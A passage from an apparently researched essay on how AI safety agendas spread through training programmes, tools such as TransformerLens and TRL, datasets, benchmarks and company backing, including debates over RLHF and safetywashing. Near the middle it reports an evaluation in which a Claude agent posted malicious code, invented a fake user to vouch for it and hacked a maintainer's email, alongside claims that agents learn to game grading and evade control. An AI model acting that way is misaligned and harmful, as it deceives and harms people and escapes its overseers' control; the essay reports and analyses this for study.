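A critic replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it is partly responsible for their interests. This argument has become stronger as more mentors have applied. In 2023 MATS approached seven governance researchers and only one was interested. For winter 2025 it had 87 prospective mentors who wanted a total of 223 fellows, more than twice the number of fellows it took the following summer. With that many prospective mentors, a programme can decide which agendas get trained researchers, and MATS again reduced the share of interpretability.

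Individual mentors have even more influence over who joins an agenda. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who had also applied through the main process. Fourteen scored too low to pass its second stage, but mentors ranked eight of those 14 among the people they wanted, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Some of those rankings may have been Nanda's own, so they don't prove that he was right about the trainees, but the programme's standard score would have kept most of the 23 out.

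Programmes can also draw people away from an agenda. Thomas Larsen said that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics. MATS led him to think harder about which problems mattered, and he went on to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then in AI policy. Infra-Bayesianism had very few researchers, so losing even one potential recruit to a better-known programme could matter.

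Programmes can explain only part of the spread, because the field has also grown outside them. In the conference count, which covers only ICLR and ICML for 2026, most of that year's safety papers had no detected tie to the listed training programmes, safety organisations or funders. Programmes probably had their largest effect on small agendas, where ten new researchers make a visible difference, and on the leadership of larger ones.

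### What rejected applicants could show

The best available test would compare fellows with some of the rejected applicants. Rejected applicants are less experienced than fellows on average, so a comparison with all of them would attribute to the programme differences that came from selection. The 63 or so people on the waiting list for summer 2026 would be a fairer comparison group, because mentors had ranked them too.

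In an invented example, 90 of the 120 people with offers (75%) work in alignment two years later, as do 38 of the 63 on the waiting list (60%). MATS might then claim credit for the difference of 15 percentage points, or about 18 people, instead of all 90. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 29 points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to get a useful estimate.

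MATS's own analysis suggests that comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff could work. Information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. If selection is this noisy, chance probably decides many cases near the cutoff, so the two groups should be fairly similar. But mentors rated only admitted fellows, who had already passed several tests, so applications may predict success better across the whole pool.

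Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. Others will have gone to SPAR, ARENA or Anthropic. Comparing accepted with rejected applicants would therefore measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best option, which could be small even if training as a whole matters a great deal.

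To learn how agendas spread, researchers would have to record what people work on as well as whether they have a job in the field. They could take every applicant a mentor had ranked and check, a few years later, how many were working on that mentor's agenda without the mentor as co-author, employer or supervisor. If fellows did so no more often than applicants on the waiting list, the programme would have helped their careers without spreading the agenda.

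## Shared tools, datasets and benchmarks

ARENA's interpretability course teaches newcomers to run experiments in TransformerLens, an open-source code library. Callum McDougall, who wrote the tutorials, called the library invaluable to ARENA's creation in a comment on its Manifund fundraising page, *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. Courses and tools therefore often spread an agenda together, but a tool's use can also be tracked separately through downloads, copied code and papers that depend on it.

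### A first experiment before and after TransformerLens

One way to find the induction heads in GPT-2 Small is to give the model the same random tokens twice and look at what each of its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) attends to. But most software for running language models is designed to return only the output.

In 2021 a student would have written hooks, short pieces of code that copy or change numbers partway through a model's computation. According to *nnterp* (2025), early researchers wrote their hooks by hand, and each model architecture names its parts differently. Hooks written for one architecture might therefore fail on another.

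*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an in-house tool at Anthropic for reading and altering any part of a model, even one too large for a single computer. The team used it for nearly all its interpretability work. It helped even with small models, because a server kept them loaded so researchers could get their first graph sooner. But the code was closely tied to Anthropic's own systems, so the company offered outsiders a description and advice instead of a program they could run.

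Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that description, later left Anthropic and tried independent research. He wrote TransformerLens because the lack of open tools frustrated him, and based its main features on Anthropic's tool. The code became public in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software.

| Task | Before TransformerLens | With TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Load a model | Download it and learn how its code is organised | Write one line of code |
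| Record its internal activity | Write a hook for each part of interest | Write one more line, which records everything |
| Change its internal activity | Write a hook that fits that model's code | Attach a short function at a named point |
| Repeat the experiment on another model | Rewrite the hooks | Change the model's name, if the library supports it |
| Learn the techniques | Work from papers and their code | Adapt tutorials with exercises and solutions |
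| Study a very large model | Find enough computing power | Find enough computing power |

*eDIF* (2025) points out that users of TransformerLens and similar libraries still had to host the models themselves. This requirement is a serious limit. A later service, NDIF, lets researchers run experiments on shared copies of large models hosted elsewhere.

TransformerLens also moved some of the work from students to its maintainers, who had to rewrite every new architecture in the library's common format. Larson (2026) acknowledged in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models had lagged behind the field. Version 3.0 wraps the versions of models that Hugging Face already hosts instead of rewriting them. It supports about 9,000 models from 48 architectures, while version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

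### Who uses the interpretability tools

In late April 2026, DepScope listed 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens and 18,241 for SAELens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. The two numbers overlap because SAELens requires TransformerLens and normally installs it automatically. If every SAELens download had also triggered a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's weekly downloads would have come from anywhere else. The true number is probably higher, since many people who install SAELens already have TransformerLens. Automated tests also download packages repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of people.

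Code that depends on a library is better evidence, because somebody had to write it. A commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The total may include coursework and abandoned projects.

The earliest work was less independent. TransformerLens's own page lists eight research papers and posts that used it, mostly from 2023, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which appears to be by outsiders, repeats another group's study of how language models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. The original code needed a lot of repair, but because both groups loaded their models through TransformerLens, the second group could run the same experiments on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

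Nanda, who founded the library, no longer runs it. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer introduced himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience. Meyer's former colleague Jonah Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. Nanda paid for two months of Meyer's work on version 3.0 after he himself had stopped contributing code.

Joseph Bloom used the TransformerLens library to study models trained to choose actions, and later maintained another tool, SAELens, with David Chanin. The project's description, *SAE Lens*, lists helping to create safe and aligned AI among its aims. Other people then adapted Bloom's code. For example, saev, a package for studying image models, started as a copy of another user's copy. SAELens's download figures would not include this kind of reuse.

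Neuronpedia is a website, so it needs no installation. Users can browse a model's features, test them on their own text and turn them up or down, according to its *Introduction*. It began as a game in which the public explained what neurons responded to, with the aim of making AI safer. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. But the game served only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 Neuronpedia dropped it and began building for researchers.

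*Announcing Neuronpedia* describes sparse autoencoders and their data as scattered across different places in incompatible formats, which made them hard to compare. Large companies now support Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for tracing the steps behind a model's answer, with a display hosted by Neuronpedia. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) reported that visitors could search more than 64 million features from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. That number counts the features available on the site, and people may have looked at far fewer.

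### TRL and the market for preference training

Tools for training models have many more users. Leandro von Werra's *TRL* began as a research codebase and became Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and other rewards. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month, about 36 times the rate for TransformerLens. Ecosyste.ms' *trl* page gives a lower count of 2.4 million and lists 47 packages that depend on the library.

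The TRL library has more than 75 training methods, including reward modelling and direct preference optimisation. Its announcement describes it as general-purpose and mentions no safety aim. Two other projects, Unsloth and Axolotl, built their own training software on it. By the time TRL's developers noticed this, renaming a single setting could break programs with thousands of users.

Hugging Face also compared TRL with eight other systems, and their ranking depended heavily on the measure used. LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub), nearly four times as many as TRL, but less than 1% as many downloads. Its users may mostly copy the code from GitHub, and the download count would not include those copies.

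A feature can go unused even in a popular library. TRL's developers once added a common interface for judging a model's outputs, but almost nobody used it. The developers concluded that the interface did not match how people evaluated models.

### Preference datasets

Anyone who trains a reward model also needs comparisons between replies. In 2022, Anthropic released about 170,000 that it had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In each, a person had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. The Stanford team behind direct preference optimisation and the Google team that compared AI with human feedback both used this dataset, so neither had to hire people to write and compare thousands of conversations.

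For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human judges with GPT-4. They collected about 64,000 prompts, got four answers to each from various models, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. They wanted to give open-source developers feedback on a scale that only large companies could afford. Within a month, Hugging Face had used the ratings to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, without collecting any human comparisons.

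Errors in a shared dataset also spread to the projects that use it. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, noticed that some very poor answers in UltraFeedback had received top overall scores because of a processing error, and published a corrected version. Anyone who had trained a model on the original would have rewarded some of those answers.

### Safety benchmarks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was one of four benchmarks for language models with an explicit safety purpose. Its 817 questions test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. Owain Evans had also worked on Ought's experiment with arguments. Hugging Face, which had no part in making the test, included it in its public ranking of open models in 2023. Developers who wanted a high place in that ranking then had to care about their TruthfulQA score, whatever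 they thought about alignment.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), led by the Center for AI Safety, lists 510 harmful requests and measures how often an attack gets a model to comply. It lets researchers compare attacks and defences on the same requests, which earlier studies had rarely done. In January 2025 the networking company Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 50 HarmBench prompts and reported that every attack succeeded. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it had a commercial reason to publish the result.

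*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests the reward models used in RLHF. Each item contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the score is the share of items where the model prefers the better answer. The institute wanted to make reward models easier to study, because companies had published little about them. Nvidia soon cited a first-place result on the test when advertising its own reward model.

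*MACHIAVELLI* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the older tradition of testing agents in games. It uses 134 text adventures in which an agent chooses among written options and earns points for achieving goals. Annotations on each scene record whether the agent has deceived others, harmed them or gained power, so researchers can see whether training for points makes it behave worse. The benchmark takes more work to run than the other three because the agent has to play through long stories instead of answering separate questions.

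### How a score can narrow research

When researchers share a metric, they have a reason to improve whatever it measures. Sparse autoencoders are a documented example, because researchers could present a new design as progress just by showing that it had lower reconstruction error.

*SAEBench* (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including how interpretable their features were, how well they separated different concepts and whether they helped remove knowledge from a model. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical results.

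The Matryoshka autoencoder trains small dictionaries of features inside larger ones, so that general features must remain useful without the specialised ones. It scored slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have had reason to abandon it. SAEBench scores could also become misleading if developers began to design autoencoders around its eight measures, though a design is less likely to do well on eight measures by accident than on one.

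### Why some resources attracted fewer people

Researchers used two environments, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, to test impact measures. Both had clear safety purposes and public code, but interest in impact measures still faded. Gridworlds contained small puzzles about eight safety problems. In several puzzles, the system received one score while researchers judged it by another, hidden score that also counted unwanted behaviour.

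Rohin Shah and others ran the BASALT contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 2022 to encourage research on learning from human feedback. Entrants had to create Minecraft players that could, for example, find a cave or build a house in the style of a village. No program could score these tasks, so people watched recordings and chose the better player. Outsiders took part, and a team led by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory won first place in 2021. But its entry combined learned behaviour with hand-written rules, so the contest did not necessarily reward the kind of research it was meant to promote.

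A solution to a safety gridworld mainly interested people who already accepted that the puzzle represented a real danger. Christiano and colleagues developed their human-feedback method on Atari games and simulated robots, tasks on which reinforcement learning researchers already competed, so a better result would interest people who had never thought about safety. Being toy settings may have limited the gridworlds' spread, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Atari games and simulated robots were toys too.

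Poor timing is a better explanation for BASALT than for Gridworlds. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword until 2022, but the number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily throughout and remained the most common topic across the conferences until 2024. Gridworlds, which was designed for reinforcement learning, came out in 2017 and so had about six years in which that field was large and growing. BASALT's second contest ended around the time ChatGPT appeared.

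A lack of commercial interest could explain all three cases. No company could promote a product by showing that it avoided knocking over a vase in a simulated room, whereas Cisco and Nvidia could use HarmBench and RewardBench to promote what they sold. BASALT also needed human judges, so a student with a new method could not get a comparable score outside the contest without paying people to watch Minecraft.

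### Did the tools come before the demand?

A tool that causes an agenda to spread should make outside work grow faster than similar work that the tool does not help. For TransformerLens, the figures in *Unboxing the Black Box* and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* allow a rough comparison:

| Papers per year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1 times |
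| Keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7 times |
| AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 48 | 101 | 370 | 7.7 times |

The publication figures are compatible with TransformerLens having had a large effect on the growth of mechanistic interpretability, or none. The field grew much faster than explainable AI, as one would expect if the library mattered, but safety research as a whole grew just as fast, and most of it had no use for the library. Language-model papers also nearly tripled in 2023 alone. The baseline for mechanistic interpretability is only three papers, so one more in 2022 would have cut its growth from 7.7-fold to 5.8-fold.

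Nanda wanted the library for his own work, and Anthropic had already built a similar tool, so some demand existed before August 2022. He wrote in *200 COP in MI*, part of his list of open problems, that the library had greatly sped up his research. Students without access to a company's software probably gained more, because their alternative was often to choose another subject.

TRL is a clearer case of a tool that came before the demand for it. Its first code was written by early 2020, soon after Ziegler and colleagues applied human feedback to language models. By the rough count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, preprints on RLHF were still rare in 2021, before ChatGPT gave developers a reason to want the method. TRL may have let them adopt it sooner, but several other libraries were available by then, so most could probably have done so without it.

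SAELens came out when sparse autoencoders were already in demand. The studies by Cunningham and Bricken that made the method popular appeared in autumn 2023. In June 2024, when SAELens was about two months old, it had 2,577 downloads a month, according to its Ecosyste.ms page. By May 2026 it had about 79,000 a month, 30 times as many, even though DeepMind's interpretability team had given the method lower priority in March 2025. Two counts are too few to show whether most of that rise came before or after DeepMind's announcement.

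The latest version of TransformerLens allows a better test. It added thousands of models at once in April 2026, while others had been available in the library for years. Researchers could compare how many outside papers study the internals of each group before and after that date. An increase only for the newly added models would be hard to attribute to general enthusiasm for interpretability. The difference might still be small, because NNsight, the software behind NDIF, already let researchers study many of those models without TransformerLens.

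## What happens to the safety purpose when a method becomes mainstream

General-purpose software such as TRL lets companies use RLHF just to make an assistant polite and helpful. A method can therefore spread while its original purpose is lost.

Three signs would suggest that a method has lost its safety purpose. Authors may stop giving safety as a motive. They may report how well a system behaves on average, but not how badly it behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Or they may work on problems that matter for products and neglect those that matter for controlling more capable systems.

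Stated motives are the easiest sign to check that research still has a safety purpose, but the least reliable, because authors write for reviewers and funders. An author's employer is also a poor guide, now that most safety papers have no detected tie to the field's own organisations. Testing for worst-case behaviour is a better sign. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of conversations still fails 1,000 times in a million, and an attacker may need only one failure. The choice of problems is probably the best sign, because someone worried about systems more capable than their supervisors has to study tasks that people can't judge, which a company that wants a pleasant assistant can leave out.

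### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he had worked on RLHF. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system on questions that people cannot answer alone. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. A working version would let researchers observe the failures and build debate and amplification from the same parts. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models by about the end of 2018, a schedule he later called 2.5 times too optimistic.

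Christiano counted an improvement to RLHF as alignment research only if it addressed an important failure. Examples include failures on tasks that human overseers can't easily judge, and cases where a model's answers leave out information it seems to have. Outsiders can apply this test to a paper's experiments without guessing at the motives behind them.

He also thought the commercial effect of RLHF was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Avoiding RLHF might also have made progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then caught up quickly.

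### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had advanced AI research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable before learning that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023. That made it an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could probably accept.

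Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka, who was more critical, estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building more capable systems and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect, or four to eight weeks, to RLHF. All these figures are informal guesses.

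Much depends on whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he thought it had no commercial future. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess. Sydney is also a poor comparison because users had manipulated it through its search results, and ChatGPT had no web search at the time. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of InstructGPT with an imitation-trained model is better evidence that RLHF made a difference.

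It is also unclear how soon anyone else would have used the method in a product. Habryka said Anthropic was the only other capable laboratory with RLHF and had many of the same people. But DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF two months before ChatGPT. According to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of alignment research inside AI companies, Geoffrey Irving led that work. Irving had worked on human feedback with Christiano at OpenAI, so Sparrow doesn't show what companies would have done without the founders and their colleagues.

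Christiano conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, because debate and amplification needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models than against RLHF itself.

### When models learn to game the grading

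Whether RLHF can serve its original purpose depends partly on how well people can judge a model's answers. People make mistakes, disagree with one another and miss well-hidden errors. Their mistakes add to the risk of reward hacking. More data and clearer instructions can reduce some of these problems, but people can't reliably reward correct answers if they can't tell which answers are correct.

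Christiano's warnings have become much starker. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that developers train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

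By November he was more pessimistic. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the lectures' technical argument that RLHF rewards a system for a high score instead of for actually helping, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

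Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it invented a user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email.

The warning is consistent with Christiano's 2023 defence, in which he already expected simple versions of the approach to run into trouble, but it is harder to square with his hope that RLHF would lead to adequate fixes. In an interview from the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

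The danger that now worries Christiano comes from training against a score, so it would remain even if every developer stopped using human comparisons, as DeepSeek largely has.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

A field can also lose sight of safety through the way it measures progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as misrepresenting general capability improvements as safety improvements. To see how easily this could happen, they checked whether more capable models automatically did better on safety benchmarks.

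They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

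ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 for safety. The last two models' ranks each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

For alignment, the researchers used two common tests of whether people like a model's answers:

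| Benchmark | Who judges the answers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Language models | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between pairs of capability tests, 67.5%, and concluded that the alignment benchmarks largely measured capability. The comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. The combined score explained 70.8% of the variation, so a typical capability test would correlate with it at roughly √0.708, or 84%. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is clearly lower.

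The results are good evidence that a developer could improve both scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as alignment. They are weaker evidence about RLHF itself, because developers had tuned all 26 models to follow instructions. If tuning had improved every model's behaviour by about the same amount, these correlations would not show it.

Neither benchmark would reliably detect a model that pleases its judges by misleading them. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, though they acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test could have a low correlation because its scores are mostly noise.

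### A pilot study of ten papers

For the pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten alignment papers for five practices:

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets a standard of transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
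| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets a standard of complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

All four papers with worst-case results were about red-teaming or robustness, where researchers try to make systems fail. None of the four RLHF papers or the two mechanistic interpretability papers had any. One would expect this if popular methods had lost their safety purpose, but so few papers are weak evidence. By the formula Navaie used for his intervals, as many as 49% of all RLHF papers could include worst-case results even if a random sample of four had none.

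Navaie also coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. He plans a full study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If 12 of those were about RLHF and none had worst-case results, the upper limit on the share of RLHF papers with such results would still be 24%. To show that anything had been lost, he would also need to code the founders' early papers, which may have had no more worst-case tests than later ones.

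No paper passed on independent verification, partly because to pass, a paper had to cite a replication, an audit or an outside test of its own main claim, and few papers can do that when they first appear.

### What an insular field misses

An alignment agenda that stays among people who share its purpose can suffer in other ways. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community whose members often share funders, offices and homes, and publish much of their work on forums without formal review. This makes research fast, whereas even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. But insularity also lets a few ideas dominate, and newcomers may reinvent methods that other fields already have.

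David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Adoption by companies doesn't necessarily bring more scrutiny. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people outside the research team who reviewed papers before publication mostly commented on how the work would look rather than whether it was right.

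Outside researchers have sometimes provided the scrutiny a method lacked. For example, researchers at New York University ran early tests of debate, and a Stanford-led team built a benchmark for steering. Wider adoption also brings far more researchers to a method than its founders could have hired or trained.

People can contribute to safety without being motivated by it. Language researchers were using probes to study grammar long before DeepMind used one to detect harmful requests, so the stated motive of the early work was a poor guide to its value for safety. But outsiders have little reason to take on problems that only matter for safety, especially if the work is slow or hard to publish.

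### Ngo's case against "alignment research"

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, draws a more radical conclusion from these companies' history, arguing that "alignment research" no longer has any widely used definition under which it is reliably good for the world. His main evidence is a series of projects that people justified as safety research but also advanced commercial AI.

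At OpenAI, John Schulman's team built WebGPT, a model that could search the web, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, Irving helped start work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Anthropic built the kind of system it then set out to align, a general-purpose assistant, as a "laboratory for alignment".

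Ngo thinks the effects of speeding up AI are too hard to predict, so he doesn't claim to know that it was harmful. He thinks the same uncertainty lets people find a safety argument for whatever they already want to do. For example, some argued that faster progress now would leave less room for sudden progress later. This argument works only if something else will limit progress later, but safety researchers used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, until few limits remained.

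Some of Ngo's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the finding that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger, and says the larger model had supervised tuning, but it was the original GPT-3, which had none. He also says that most of the advanced oversight methods RLHF was supposed to lead to never came. DeepMind's debate training in August 2026 is a partial counterexample, though it came eight years after Irving and colleagues proposed debate. Ngo's account is also hard to test because he infers motives largely from results, and a sincere researcher whose work happened to be profitable would look much like an insincere one.

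In a reply, Sam, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agreed that he should change course if people like Christiano had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms of their work and largely ignored the benefits. He said that current models mostly don't cause havoc, and that many reason in text that people can read. He also expected almost any real progress on alignment to have commercial value, because many of the most visible flaws in AI products are alignment problems. Ngo answered that some of the good news was luck, and that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

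Sam also said he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work depends on confidential details of Anthropic's training. Other work would make rival models more valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. Commercial value can therefore slow the spread of safety research as well as encourage it.

A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague also replied. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, but chose not to write them up. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Researchers get almost no credit for ideas they hold back, so agendas with commercial uses may attract more people and money even when everyone involved cares about safety.

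## Which factors mattered most: comparisons between cases

Learning from human feedback and from AI feedback spread furthest, as expected if commercial uses attract people and money. But both also had public code, clear papers and the backing of a well-funded company. Comparing all ten agendas helps show which of these factors the other successful agendas shared and which the failed ones also had.

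### Ten agendas and seven factors

A factor counts here only if it existed before most of the outside work on an agenda or, where there was little outside work, if it appeared within about four years of the founding paper or post. For example, MATS lists a benchmark for scalable oversight among the outputs of its winter 2025 cohort, but that work came too late to explain the early debate experiments. This rule makes it harder to credit each success with whatever factors one expected to find. "No" means the public record shows no sign of the factor.

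| Factor | "Yes" | "Part" |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A company paid a team to work on the agenda | A company paid for closely related work |
| Test | Outsiders could score their results on a test or measure they had not designed | Outsiders had shared data but no agreed score |
| Tools | Outsiders could reuse public code or trained models | – |
| Students | Newcomers learned the agenda from a mentor or course | – |
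| Paper | The founding work states a problem, a procedure and a result | – |
| Product | The method improved something companies sold or were about to sell | One organisation built a product on the idea |
| Merit | The method had beaten serious alternatives in a published test | The method had shown promise only on toy problems or in limited tests |

The company can be the founders' own employer. Adoption by an outside company is already a form of spread, so using it to explain spread would be circular.

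The outcome is "products" if companies that employed none of the agenda's founders used the method in models they released. It is "research" if at least three independent groups published work on the agenda, and "little" if fewer than three did.

| Agenda | Spread | Company | Test | Tools | Students | Paper | Product | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Products | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
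| Constitutional AI and AI feedback | Products | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| Sparse autoencoders | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| Debate | Research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| Assistance games | Research | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| Iterated amplification | Little | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Part |
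| Attainable utility preservation | Little | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Little | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shard theory | Little | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. Companies rarely say how their engineers learned a method, so the "No" that human and AI feedback get for students is uncertain. Sparse autoencoders get a "Yes" for a shared test because anyone could measure reconstruction error, although that measure turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness.

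A legible founding paper is the only factor that all six successes had. It was not sufficient, because iterated amplification and attainable utility preservation also had one but failed. It may be necessary, but the evidence is weak because only two agendas lacked one. If those two had been picked at random from the ten agendas, both would have been among the four failures 13% of the time (4/10 × 3/9). With seven factors compared, finding one such pattern by chance would not be surprising.

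Public tools and trained students seem to have mattered less. Four of the six successes had public tools, as did two of the four failures, and the counts for trained students are the same. The two agendas that reached products apparently did so without mentors, while infra-Bayesianism and shard theory had mentors and stayed small.

The successes and failures differed most in company backing, which five of the six successes and one of the four failures had. Assistance games, the one success without it, spread through universities. If they were counted as a failure because AI companies ignored them, every remaining success would have had company backing. The apparent importance of companies therefore depends partly on whether spread means use in research or commercial use.

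Several factors always appear together. Every agenda with a legible paper had also shown some technical promise, partly because a paper must contain a result to count as legible. Infra-Bayesianism and shard theory have identical marks, so comparing them can't show which of the six factors they lack mattered. AI feedback reused the tools and training process of human feedback, and sparse autoencoders drew on the people and tools of mechanistic interpretability, so the six successes are closer to four separate cases.

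### Debate and iterated amplification

Debate and iterated amplification are closely comparable cases. Both came out of OpenAI in 2018, Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, and both methods were meant to help people supervise systems on questions too hard to judge directly. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) still lists both under scalable oversight. Yet at least four groups with no apparent link to the founders have since worked on debate, while Ought, the main outside group to test amplification, moved on to other work.

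The shared authors and employer can't explain this difference. A lack of tools can't explain it either, because Ought had released reusable material, while most debate groups built their own experiments.

A useful first experiment can also be smaller for debate than for amplification. A researcher can test debate with two debaters, a judge and a set of questions with known answers, and learn something from a single round. The benefits of amplification are supposed to come from many layers of questions and many cycles of training, and Ought's experiment never reached that scale. The failure of a small amplification experiment is therefore weak evidence about the full method, so an outsider has less reason to start.

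Another difference is that Geoffrey Irving kept working on debate after he left OpenAI, while the amplification paper's three authors all turned to other problems. Irving's later work gave other groups new theory to build on. However, the New York University group began its experiments without him and continued after two null results, so a persistent founder was not necessary for the first independent experiments. This makes having an experiment that needed few resources a somewhat better explanation, though one pair of cases can't settle the question.

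Debate and amplification also competed for the same people, since someone interested in supervising capable systems could work on debate instead of amplification. Prover–estimator debate also adopted the idea of breaking a claim into parts. Debate's growth may therefore have caused some of amplification's decline.

### Human feedback and assistance games

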